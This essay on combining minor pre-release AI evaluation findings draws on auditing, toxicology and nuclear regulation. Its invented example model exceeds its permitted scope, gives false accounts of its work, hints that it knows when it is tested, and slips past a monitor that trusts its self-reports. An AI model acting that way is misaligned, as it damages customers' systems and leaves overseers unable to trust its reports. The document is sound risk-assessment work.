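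The most worrying objection is that if small findings can add up to a delay, staff who want to release on time have a reason not to record them. They could run fewer tests, describe a finding as an "observation" or raise the threshold below which findings count as trivial. The developer might then know less about its model than if it had never promised to re-examine minor findings.

Auditing hasn't fully solved this problem either. Under the American standard, auditors must evaluate every control flaw they notice, but they don't have to search for flaws less severe than a material weakness. They therefore may not issue a report stating that they noted no such flaws. They must tell the company's managers in writing about every flaw they identified. An AI developer could go further by deciding in advance which tests it will run and the level below which a finding counts as trivial, so that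 people would notice a missing result. It also matters who keeps the list of tests and whether they have a stake in the release date.

Judging findings only one at a time creates a bad incentive too. When the SEC issued the 1999 bulletin, it said some companies were increasingly using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. They knew the limit and stayed below it. A developer that knows no one will add up its findings could also adjust a test until the result just passes, or split one broad failure into several narrow ones. People can abuse either rule, but examining the findings again together at least makes this kind of abuse easier to detect.

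Finally, a developer might argue that it already allowed for combinations when it set its limits. If each limit is a tenth of the total risk it will tolerate, five findings below their limits can't together exceed that total, so there is no need to examine them again.

That argument works if the developer set its limits that way and knew roughly how many findings to expect. Twenty findings at the same limits could carry twice the tolerated risk. The sum also leaves out incidents that require two failures at once. Margins often have other purposes, as the one in the EU's Code of Practice does, and a margin needed for those purposes can't also cover the combined effect of minor findings. Auditors also work to a stricter figure than materiality, called performance materiality, partly to leave room for errors that add up, but they still total the errors they find.

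### How to find out whether a second look helps

The rules in auditing and medicine require a second look, which shows that people with long experience consider it worthwhile, but not that it improves decisions. The historical cases offer only limited support. Reviewing the warnings together would probably have helped OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but NASA considered years of foam strikes together and became more confident.

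A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect findings from past AI releases, including many that caused no trouble, and remove anything that reveals the model or the outcome. One group of reviewers would judge each finding separately, while another would also judge them together. The researchers could then compare how many harmful releases each group would have stopped and how many harmless ones it would have delayed. They need the second count because a group that objected to every release would stop all the harmful ones.

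### A procedure for re-examining minor findings

The following procedure is a synthesis of the methods from auditing, medical devices and safety cases. It is not an established standard.

1. **Record every finding above a trivial level.** Set that level before testing. For each finding, write down the result, the limit, the expected exposure and the tests that produced it. Record the tests that found nothing as well.
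2. **Group the findings by shared harm, shared cause and shared safeguard.** A finding may belong to several groups. Remove any significant finding first and deal with it separately.
3. **Test whether the findings occur together.** Start with the pairs that would do the most damage, and check whether one failure makes another more likely or harder to detect.
4. **Judge each group, then the whole model.** Ask whether each group is more dangerous than its separate findings suggested. Then combine the groups, counting each harm once.
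5. **Record the reasons.** Include what the reviewers accepted, why they accepted it and what would make them reconsider.

The invented model shows how this might work in practice. All the new figures below are invented too.

Suppose the developer defines a trivial result as one below 10% of its limit. Findings A to E are at 40% to 80% of their limits, so all five go on the list. The developer leaves out the spelling mistakes because no number of them could do serious harm.

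| What the findings share | Findings | What the developer needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: damage to a customer's systems | A, D | Does the model misreport its own oversteps? |
| Possible cause: training that rewarded the appearance of success | A, D, E | Does the model admit failure when a task is impossible? |
| Safeguard: a monitor that relies partly on the model's own account | A, D | Does the monitor miss oversteps that the model misreports? |
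| Safeguard: a filter that reads one message at a time | B, C | Does the model give more chemical help in long conversations with distressed users? |

The last group would be easy to overlook, because B and C belong to different fields and probably different teams. A person with a delusion about an enemy might ask, over many messages, for help making a poison, without any one message triggering the filter.

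To test A and D together, the developer first runs 240,000 agent tasks in a copy of a real working environment, which looks less like a test. The model oversteps 20 times, or once in 12,000 tasks. At the original rate of 1 in 20,000, the developer would expect 12 oversteps and would see 20 or more only about 2% of the time. The true rate is therefore probably higher than the rate measured in the first tests, although the new figure is still within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

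The developer then restarts the model ten times from just after each of the 20 oversteps and asks for a report each time. Of the 200 reports, 60 (30%) are false. If A and D were independent, the developer would expect fewer than one false report. Because the 200 reports come from only 20 oversteps, the true rate could differ a good deal from 30%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as Finding D's 0.06%.

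At 2 million tasks a day, these figures mean about 167 oversteps, and the model misreports 50 of them. If the monitor misses 40% of those 50, 20 oversteps a day will go unnoticed. No single finding crosses its limit, but the group is more dangerous than A and D seemed when the developer judged them separately.

The result for B and C is more reassuring, with no sign that the two findings make each other worse. In 2,000 long conversations with simulated distressed users who ask about hazardous chemicals, the model gives partial help 9 times. At Finding B's ordinary rate of 0.4%, the developer would expect 8. However, a test of this size can't rule out a true rate about twice the ordinary one.

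The developer can now judge the whole model. The developer still tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a serious incident, defines "serious incident" the same way for every finding, and adds up its estimates without assuming any overlap.

| Stage | A and D, including hidden oversteps | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finding judged separately | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| After the joint tests | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
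| Agents can't make irreversible changes, and the monitor reads system logs | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Distressed users also get a more cautious version of the model | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The third row shows why the developer has to judge the whole model after judging the groups of findings. At that point, the developer has dealt with the dangerous combination of A and D and found no interaction between B and C, but the total is still too high until the protection for distressed users brings it below 1%.

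The developer should repeat the relevant tests with the new safeguards before relying on the last row. It has already used more realistic tests to revise the estimates for A and D, so it shouldn't also raise them to account for E. But E may mean that the estimates for B and C are too low, and a total of 0.9% leaves little room to raise them. A cautious developer would run more realistic tests of B and C too, or begin with a smaller release.

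The record should state that the reviewers accepted B and C partly because of a test that could have missed a doubling of the rate. It should also list the changes that would reopen the decision, such as use above 2 million tasks a day or permission for agents to make irreversible changes. Reviewers of the next model can then compare their findings with this record. If that model oversteps once in 11,000 tasks in the same environment, it will still pass the limit, but the reviewers will know to check whether the rate is rising from one model to the next.

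## How can harms that have no price be combined?

In the worked example, new safeguards reduced the total yearly risk of a serious incident to 0.9%. That total counts a poisoning and a wiped customer database as one serious incident each. Most people would consider the poisoning worse, but a developer who wants to give it more weight has to specify how much more.

Financial auditors mostly avoid this problem. If a company overstates its sales by £200,000 and leaves out £150,000 of costs, its reported profit is £350,000 too high. The errors can be added because a pound of either changes the reported profit by the same amount, and many readers of the accounts want to know the profit.

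Suppose that, in one year, an AI model contributes to two deaths, exposes the medical records of 300 people and leads 5% of a hospital's patients to stop trusting its advice. An evaluator can count each of these, but adding the deaths to the people whose records were exposed gives 302, which isn't a meaningful measure of total harm. If the evaluator counted pages of records instead of people, the total would rise into the thousands even though nobody had suffered more harm.

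Developers can try to convert the harms into one unit, measure each finding against its own limit, sort the findings into grades, or judge them together in a written assessment. Each method works for some findings but gives misleading results for others.

### Converting harms into money, deaths or healthy years

To compare deaths with property damage, economists often estimate what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, and doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

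Health researchers often count years of healthy life instead, which lets them compare illnesses with deaths. They give each condition a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). A year with a condition weighted at 0.5 counts as half a healthy year lost, so 80 people who each spend a year with it lose as much as one person who dies 40 years early. Anyone who finds that comparison wrong is rejecting the unit's main assumption, that many small losses can equal one large one.

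The developer of the invented model could use healthy years to compare Finding B (partial help with hazardous chemistry) with Finding C (encouraging delusions). Suppose the model has 50,000 conversations a day with distressed users. At C's measured rate, it encourages a delusion in 10 of them, or 3,650 a year. If one in 100 of these leads to three months of illness with a weight of 0.5, about 4.6 healthy years are lost to C each year. Suppose B carries a 0.5% yearly chance of a poisoning that kills ten people, each 40 years early. The loss from B is then 2 healthy years a year on average, less than half the loss from C.

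But if only one in 1,000 encouraged delusions leads to illness, C amounts to less than half a year and B is the larger harm. The common unit makes the comparison possible, but the result still depends on a guess about what happens after the conversation ends.

### What the risk models have produced so far

Cyberattacks are the easiest harm to price because much of the damage is already financial. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attempts at each type of attack by the chance of success and the damage per success. It does this with and without AI, then adds up the differences. For a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, it estimates the extra harm at $67.9 billion a year.

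That figure is proportional to an estimate of what cybercrime costs the world each year, which is about $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the same calculation gives anything from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues also chose many of the other inputs themselves and left out the help that AI gives to defenders.

They therefore draw only one strong conclusion, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year. They take $1 billion as a reference point from California's SB 53, although the law applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. Even the low end of their range is about 14 times that figure. This is a sensible way to use a rough model, but it wouldn't help a developer whose estimate was 80% of its limit.

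About 73% of the total comes from common attacks, such as phishing and widely available malware, which each do little damage. A developer who looked only for billion-dollar attacks would miss most of the harm in this model.

The $500 billion estimate counts spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, because they are harder to measure. This is a general danger of converting harms into money, since a harm that nobody can price is usually counted as zero even though everybody knows that is wrong.

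*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, covering attacks from phishing to espionage, and expresses each result as expected yearly losses in dollars. According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the aim is for a developer to eventually be able to say, for example, with 90% confidence that an AI model with a certain test score will cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year.

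The estimates are still far from that. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing several different experts, to estimate AI's effect on one type of ransomware attack. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. In two of the nine risk models, AI appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges that left out some of the worst outcomes.

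Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish them because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. An expert can object, for example, that the model's figure for ransomware gangs is double the real number, but it is hard to identify what to dispute in a verbal rating such as "moderate".

They also point out that experts tend to estimate the most likely value, and that adding these values together doesn't give a meaningful total. Suppose each of two failures costs $1 million in nine years out of ten and $100 million in the tenth. The most likely cost of each is $1 million, so adding them gives $2 million. But each costs an average of $10.9 million a year, so the expected total is nearly $22 million.

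### The price that decides the verdict

The harm from biological attacks is harder to express in dollars. Anterola and colleagues measure it in casualties so that they don't have to defend a price for a life. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) likewise proposes a score meant to resemble expected casualties per incident.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) converts a gain in AI capability into expected deaths. The report considers an AI system that enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates how many people could then make a virus without being stopped, how many would try, how likely an attack would be to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Without further safeguards, expected deaths from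 attacks by lone individuals or very small groups rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

Righetti treats the extra 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, and concludes that they would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report gave a lower median estimate, a rise from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. At Righetti's price, those 6,000 extra deaths would come to about $50 billion, half the limit Righetti uses.

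A different price would reverse that conclusion. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent gives $20 million per casualty, though the legislators didn't intend them as an exchange rate. At that price, the reviewers' 6,000 deaths would come to $120 billion.

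A developer that doesn't want to defend a particular price can report the price at which the verdict changes, which here is about $17 million per death. Decision-makers then need to agree only on whether a life should count for more or less than that.

### Why rights resist conversion

Some harms would be hard to convert into dollars even with perfect data. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on the invented model, and the tool ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. If this costs 10,000 applicants an average of $50 each in expected earnings, the total is $500,000. The tool might save employers $2 million, so a sum in dollars would favour using it. But the applicants have a right to equal treatment, and larger savings for somebody else don't justify violating it. In a dollar total, a big enough benefit can offset any harm, and people have rights partly to prevent that kind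 of trade.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) favour numbers wherever the data allow them, but write that damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative". Ziosi and colleagues add that even rough grades may not capture discrimination well. Loss of trust is also difficult to combine with other harms, because nobody can assign each error its own share of the loss. Patients might forgive a model for twenty small errors and then ignore all of its advice after the twenty-first.

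As defenders of conversion can point out, a developer who releases a model accepts some harm to rights in exchange for its benefits, whether or not anyone writes down the price. A hidden price may be less consistent than an open one, but the developer can be open about the trade without inventing a price. It can report that the tool disadvantages 10,000 women, next to the savings in dollars, and explain why it considers the release justified or not.

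### Dividing each finding by its own limit

Toxicologists have long had to judge mixtures of chemicals, each of which is below its safe limit. They often use a hazard index, which divides a person's exposure to each chemical by the limit for that chemical and adds the results:

hazard index = E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + E₃/L₃ + …

Here E is the exposure and L is the limit. If drinking water contains three chemicals at 50%, 40% and 30% of their limits, the index is 1.2. An index above 1 is a reason to investigate. It isn't a probability, and it doesn't mean that anyone will become ill, because the limits include safety margins.

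A laboratory experiment shows why toxicologists don't rely only on the separate limits. Silva and colleagues (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, an ingredient in some plastics. A mixture of all eight had a substantial effect on oestrogen-sensitive yeast, even though each chemical's concentration was too low to have a detectable effect on its own.

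The researchers also compared several ways of predicting the combined effect. Adding up the eight separate effects gave a figure that was clearly too low, as did the formula for independent risks. Adding up the doses, after adjusting for each chemical's strength, predicted the effect very well.

An invented example shows why the methods can differ so much. Suppose a chemical's effect grows with the square of its dose, so a dose of 0.1 produces 1% of the maximum effect.

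- Eight separate effects of 1% add up to 8%.
- The formula for independent risks gives 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%.
- If the chemicals are interchangeable, the yeast in effect receives one dose of 0.8, which produces 64%.

Adding up risks that testers measured separately can therefore give a total that is far too low.

Two AI failures could combine in the same way if they use up the same protection. Suppose a customer's staff can check 20 suspicious cases a day. They can handle 15 oversteps or 15 false accounts without lasting damage. If both happen on the same day, the staff leave 10 of the 30 cases unchecked. A tester who studied each failure separately would find no lasting damage from either.

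This kind of effect occurs in live fish as well as yeast. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports an effect of more than 50% from a mixture of chemicals, each at a concentration that was ineffective on its own. Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations*, note that people had argued that the risk from each such chemical was negligible because it was weak. Developers make a similar argument when they dismiss minor evaluation findings one by one.

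But the chemicals in these experiments had a lot in common. Kortenkamp's review of ten years of research, *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, concludes that adding doses predicts the combined effect of hormone-disrupting chemicals in the same category, such as those that imitate oestrogen. *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals* says the results of combined exposure are far more complex for some other effects. Chemicals can even work against each other, as *Antagonistic Effects of a Mixture of Low-Dose Nonylphenol and Di-N-Butyl Phthalate* reports in young male rats. Toxicologists therefore often calculate a separate index for each organ or type of effect.

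### A hazard index for the invented model

The same calculation for the invented model gives these results.

| Finding | Measured rate | Limit | Rate ÷ limit | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: acts outside its permitted scope | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | Damage to customers' systems |
| B: partly helps with hazardous chemistry | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.8 | Poisoning |
| C: encourages a delusion | 2 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.4 | Mental illness |
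| D: gives a false account of its work | 6 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 0.6 | Damage to customers' systems |

The four ratios add up to 2.3, but that total means little because a damaged database doesn't make a poisoning worse and no limit covers the two together. But findings A and D can both damage a customer's systems, and their ratios add up to 1.1. Although each is within its own limit, their sum is above the level at which a toxicologist would look more closely. Finding E, the model's remarks that it may be under test, has a ratio of 0.6 but isn't included in the sum because it harms nobody.

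An index of 1.1 is a warning, but its significance depends on the limits. Suppose a customer needs two hours to find and repair an overstep (A) and 15 minutes to correct a false account (D). At 2 million tasks a day, customers would spend 200 hours a day on A and 300 on D. If both were at their limits, customers would spend 400 hours on A and 500 on D. The limits allow similar amounts of harm, so it is reasonable to add the ratios.

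If each overstep took 20 hours to repair, A's limit would allow 4,000 hours of repairs a day, while D's would still allow 500. The index would remain at 1.1, but A and D together would take 2,300 hours a day to repair, far less than the developer already accepts from A alone. Koessler and colleagues identified the problem of limits that correspond to different levels of risk, and this is how it can distort a hazard index.

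The index also leaves out how the two failures interact, because it uses only their separate rates. The developer should use it to choose which findings to test together, and then rely on the results of those tests.

Where possible, the developer should replace the ratios with a common unit that covers a narrow range of harms, such as hours of repair work. Toxicologists do something similar with dioxins, a family of poisonous compounds. They convert each compound into an equivalent amount of the dioxin released in the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy, using factors that *Environmental Pollutants and Metabolic Disorders* traces to the World Health Organization. This unit works well for comparing dioxins with each other, but not with unrelated harms such as car crashes. Similarly, hours of repair work are useful for comparing A and D, but not for comparing them with very different harms.

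### Why grades don't add up

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a grade, such as low, medium or high, and the assessor grades a risk by placing it in a cell. In an example from Caputo and colleagues, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable.

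A risk matrix lets an assessor grade a privacy breach and an injury on the same scale without putting a price on either. But if the assessor gives both a severity of 3, they count as equally bad, so the assessor has set an exchange rate between them without showing the reasons for it.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix of this kind can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. It can give the same grade to very different risks, and a higher grade to the smaller of two. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, a matrix can do worse than random guessing.

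The following table adapts one of Cox's examples. Severity runs from 0 to 1. A likelihood above 50% is high, as is a severity above 0.5. A risk is "medium" if either its likelihood or its severity is high, and "low" if neither is.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 70% | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| In between | 40% | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
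| Rare and severe | 5% | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

The risk in the middle has four times the expected harm of the others but gets the lowest grade. AI findings often follow this pattern, because a model that frequently did something terrible would never get close to release.

Adding up grades creates another problem. Suppose two models each have three findings, graded from 1 to 3, and each grade represents ten times as much harm as the one below it.

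| | Grades | Sum of grades | Harm, if the grades mean $1m, $10m and $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | $102m |
| Model Y | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | $30m |

Y is the worse model by the sum of grades, but X does more than three times as much harm. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 show only the order of the grades, so the developer could just as well number the top grade 5 instead of 3. X would then score 7 and Y 6, which would reverse the ranking even though neither model had changed.

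Adding a single risk's likelihood and severity grades is correct in one case, when each step on both scales means a factor of ten. The sum then gives the rough size of the risk's expected harm, because 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. To combine several risks, the assessor has to convert each risk's grades back into an amount of harm and then add the amounts. The bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use have numerical values, so an assessor can do this, although the total will be imprecise.

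Grades are still a quick way to decide which of fifty findings to look at first. For harms without numbers, Caputo and colleagues suggest defining the grades by scenario. The top tier is a harmful scenario that happens in full, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. For lost trust, a low tier might be customers who double-check every report from the model, and the top tier might be hospital staff who ignore all of its warnings, including the correct ones. Assessors are more likely to agree on which of these they are seeing than on whether the damage to trust is "moderate". The tiers only rank the scenarios, so assessors should not add them up.

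### How assurance standards treat errors that nobody can sum

Companies also publish reports on topics such as carbon emissions, workplace injuries and human rights, and often pay an independent firm to check them. The firm can't add a missing tonne of carbon dioxide to a misleading sentence about child labour. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking information other than past financial results, still requires the firm to collect all errors that aren't clearly trivial and judge whether they matter individually or together, much as a financial auditor would. ISSA 5000, issued in 2024 by the same standards board, applies this approach to sustainability reports.

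ISSA 5000 separates figures from descriptions. For figures, the firm sets a level above which an error would matter, and can set different levels for emissions and injuries. For descriptions, it considers what could influence the decisions of the report's users. Relevant factors under these standards include how many people an error affects, whether it involves breaking a law, whether it was deliberate, and whether the wording is misleading.

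Suppose a company's report leaves out three injuries at one factory, claims that "all staff" receive safety training when contractors don't, and fails to mention a warning from a regulator. These errors can't be added up, but they all concern safety and make the company look safer than it is. A firm checking the report could reasonably conclude that together they give a false picture, even if it would have accepted each one on its own.

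An AI developer can look for the same kind of pattern. Findings D and E both make the invented model look better than it may be. D misleads customers about the work it has done, and E suggests that the test results may be too good. Neither a hazard index nor a sum in dollars would reveal that. A reviewer could write:

*The model gives a false account of about 1,200 tasks a day. Customers can check most of them, but many won't, and our own tests may understate the problem. Hospitals shouldn't rely on the model's reports until we have compared them with system logs.*

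This judgement includes the number of people or tasks affected, the reason for concern and a condition that would change the verdict. Another reviewer can dispute any of these more easily than a grade of "medium".

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, the PHIA Probability Yardstick, to reduce the ambiguity of phrases like "very unlikely". On this scale, "likely or probable" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75%. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the scale to assess whether more conflicts that don't involve great powers would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It considers three ways AI could contribute and concludes that an increase is "likely or probable", mainly because of two of them.

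The scale shows how confident assessors are that harm will rise, but not by how much. A developer could easily adopt it for likelihood, but would still need to describe the harm in enough detail for a reader to judge its severity.

### Which method suits which finding

A developer can use different methods for different risks in the same model. Ziosi and colleagues note that, in established risk management, each risk should be expressed in a form that suits it, and a single value for all risks isn't required.

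| Kind of finding | Suitable method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The harm already has a natural unit, such as money or working hours | Convert and add, and give the range | A and D, as hours of repair work |
| The harm is injury, illness or death | Count deaths or healthy years, and report the price separately if anyone converts them into money | B and C |
| Several findings share a harm, but nobody has measured the consequences | Divide each by its limit and add within the group | A and D, before the joint tests |
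| There are many findings and few numbers | Use grades to decide what to examine first, and don't add them | Fifty findings from early testing |
| The harm is to rights or trust | Judge in words, and state how many people it affects | The biased hiring tool; customers' trust after D |
| The finding is a doubt about the evidence | Widen the ranges of the results it affects | E |

For the invented model, before any new safeguards, this gives about 500 hours of repair work a day, between 2.5 and 6.6 healthy years lost annually, and a written judgement about trust. Finding E should widen both numerical estimates. The three results don't add up to one number, but a reader can see what the model may do to people and where the developer is guessing.

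## Should one bad result decide, or can good results offset it?

The hypothetical model now has three separate results instead of a total, and someone still has to decide whether to release it. A developer can base the decision on the worst result, count small findings as they accumulate, or let good results offset bad ones, and these rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

### When the worst result decides

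OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, and the highest grade became the model's overall grade. OpenAI could release the model only if its overall grade was medium or lower after safeguards.

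In the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI graded the model's risk as low in three categories and medium in persuasion. The persuasion grade made the overall grade medium, even though it was borderline. GPT-4o's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons.

Under this rule, a company can't use good results to offset a dangerous one, and it doesn't have to weigh the harm of a cyberattack against that of a poisoning. But several medium ratings count no more than one. GPT-4o would have received the same overall grade if all four categories had been medium.

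The same thing happens if the developer of the invented model divides each failure rate by its limit and takes the highest result:

overall level = max(0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6) = 0.8

Finding B (partial help with hazardous chemistry) determines the overall risk level. Findings A (oversteps), C (encouraged delusions) and D (false accounts) could all rise to 79% of their limits without changing that level. Halving all three wouldn't change it either, so the developer would get no credit for reducing them.

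In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the overall grade and the Low and Medium grades, but kept separate High and Critical thresholds for each dangerous ability. It also stopped using the framework to track persuasion, the category that had decided GPT-4o's grade. Dropping the overall grade removed a misleading label, but OpenAI didn't replace that grade with a rule for accumulated findings.

### How the American nuclear regulator counts small findings

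The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used a counting rule. Its inspectors grade problems at nuclear plants by their importance for safety, from Green (very low) through White (low) and Yellow (moderate) to Red (high). Plants also report performance indicators, which get the same colours. The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee each plant.

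The NRC has made the rule more lenient. This table compares the criteria in its *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) with those in its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which took effect on 14 May 2026.

| Column | Criteria in 2025 | Criteria since May 2026 | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green | Only Green, or Whites that the plant identified itself | Normal inspections |
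| 2 | One or two Whites in an area | Any number of other Whites | An extra inspection of how the plant dealt with the causes |
| 3 | Three Whites or one Yellow in an area | One Yellow | A broader inspection, including whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | Several Yellows or one Red | A much wider inspection, and possibly an order to shut down |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

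Until this year, three Whites in one area had the same effect as one Yellow. NRC staff argued that each White should lead to a suitable response by itself, and pointed out that no plant had moved to Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. They acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 for too long.

Crowell, one of the five commissioners, voted to keep the old rule. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, he argued that three Whites in one area suggest declining performance, and that the rule's lack of use might mean it was working. The Commission nevertheless approved the change, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

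The ten years without a case don't settle the argument. Operators may have worked harder to avoid a third White, or the rule may have been unnecessary. Some of the absence may also be due to a higher threshold. In an extract from the rules archived in 2008, the NRC treated two Whites as enough to make an area "degraded", and it raised that threshold in December 2015.

### Evidence that small findings predict trouble

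The NRC still looks for patterns among even Green findings. It records a "cross-cutting theme" if a plant has at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve identifying and resolving problems. If the theme persists for three assessment periods in a row, the NRC opens a formal issue and follows it up.

An earlier review of this programme, which the NRC staff cite, found that plants with themes were at least twice as likely as other plants to move out of Column 1 afterwards. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an event within the next year that could have led to an accident. The review compared plants with and without a cluster of findings, which an inquiry into a disaster cannot do.

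The result doesn't prove that the themes caused the decline, and a doubled risk can still be small. The NRC has changed its categories and thresholds over the years, so the current thresholds may be better or worse predictors. But the evidence supports counting findings that share a type of cause, even when each one has very little effect on safety.

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. In the decade after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised its thresholds for themes in 2015, nuclear plants crossed the new thresholds 18 times. The older criterion of four findings with the same specific cause would have produced 89 themes, half of which would have lasted only one assessment period.

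The NRC also has a class of "minor" findings below Green. Plants must correct these, but inspectors don't normally document them, according to the NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), so they usually aren't counted. An AI developer's count would likewise depend on which findings it considered too trivial to record.

### Counting the invented model's findings

Findings A to D are closest to Green, because none requires a response by itself. To copy the Action Matrix, the developer would need a White band, for example from half of a finding's limit up to the limit. A, B and D, at 50%, 80% and 60% of their limits, would then be White, and C, at 40%, would be Green.

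A and D belong to the same area because both can damage customers' systems. Under the older definition, two Whites made an area degraded, so A and D would bring closer scrutiny. The 2025 rule required three Whites, so they would not bring closer scrutiny under it.

Under the current rule, A and D wouldn't move the model to a higher column, but a plant with several Whites in one area must still analyse their causes together. Even the most lenient version of the rule would therefore prompt the developer to examine A and D together. In the worked example, testing them together revealed that the model misreported 30% of its oversteps.

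The NRC's exemption for problems that a plant identifies itself would be harder to apply to AI. It rewards operators for looking for problems, and NRC staff estimate that about 20% of White findings in the past decade would have qualified. But AI developers find most pre-release problems themselves, so the same exemption would leave few findings to count.

Counting also ignores how large a finding is within its band. Finding C would not be counted at 49% of its limit, but at 50% it would count as much as B. The method is therefore better for deciding when to investigate than whether to release, and the NRC mainly uses it that way.

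The NRC keeps a White finding open until inspectors are satisfied with the plant's response. An AI developer could do the same across releases, keeping finding A in the next model's count until it had fixed the cause, even if the new model's rate was no worse.

### Why weights can hide a grave risk

A weighted sum gives each result a score and multiplies it by a weight that reflects its importance:

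overall score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r is a result, such as a failure rate divided by its limit, and w is its weight. If the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average. The method uses all the results, so several poor results produce a worse score than a single poor one.

The table below compares three rules on the invented model and two others. Model P is at 150% of its limit for chemistry help and at 10% of its limits for the other three failures. Model Q is at 80% of every limit. The average weights all four results equally.

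| | Highest result | Average | Results at half their limit or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 80% | 58% | 3 |
| Model P | 150% | 45% | 1 |
| Model Q | 80% | 80% | 4 |

Model P is the only one that breaks a limit, yet it looks safest by both the average and the count. The highest result shows this breach but gives Q the same level as the invented model. No single column ranks all three sensibly.

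Giving chemistry (B) more weight helps but doesn't solve the problem. If it gets half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, P scores 80% and the invented model 65%. P is now the worse of the two, but its score is still below 100%, so it would pass if the developer applied the limit only to the overall score. Good results on oversteps, delusions and false accounts would then offset a dangerous result on chemistry.

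The weights are much easier to defend when they measure something, such as exposure and severity combined, which makes the sum the expected harm. A low rate of oversteps then adds little to the total but can't reduce the harm counted for a poisoning, whereas in an average every extra good result lowers the risk score.

A developer can avoid the worst mistakes by applying the rules in order. It would first veto any model with a result above its limit, which would stop Model P. It would then add up the harms that share a unit and look for clusters among the remaining findings, which would lead it to examine Model Q more closely than the invented model.

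*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, sets out a similar sequence. Assessors examine six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assess each risk area within a dimension, summarise the dimension, and only then judge the application as a whole.

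Judging each dimension separately before reaching an overall judgement is useful when dimensions conflict. For example, keeping detailed logs of an AI agent's work makes it easier to catch false accounts of that work, but exposes more private data if somebody steals the logs. An assessor who has already judged reliability and data protection separately can describe what the developer gained and gave up, which a single weighted score would not show.

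### At least as safe as the old system

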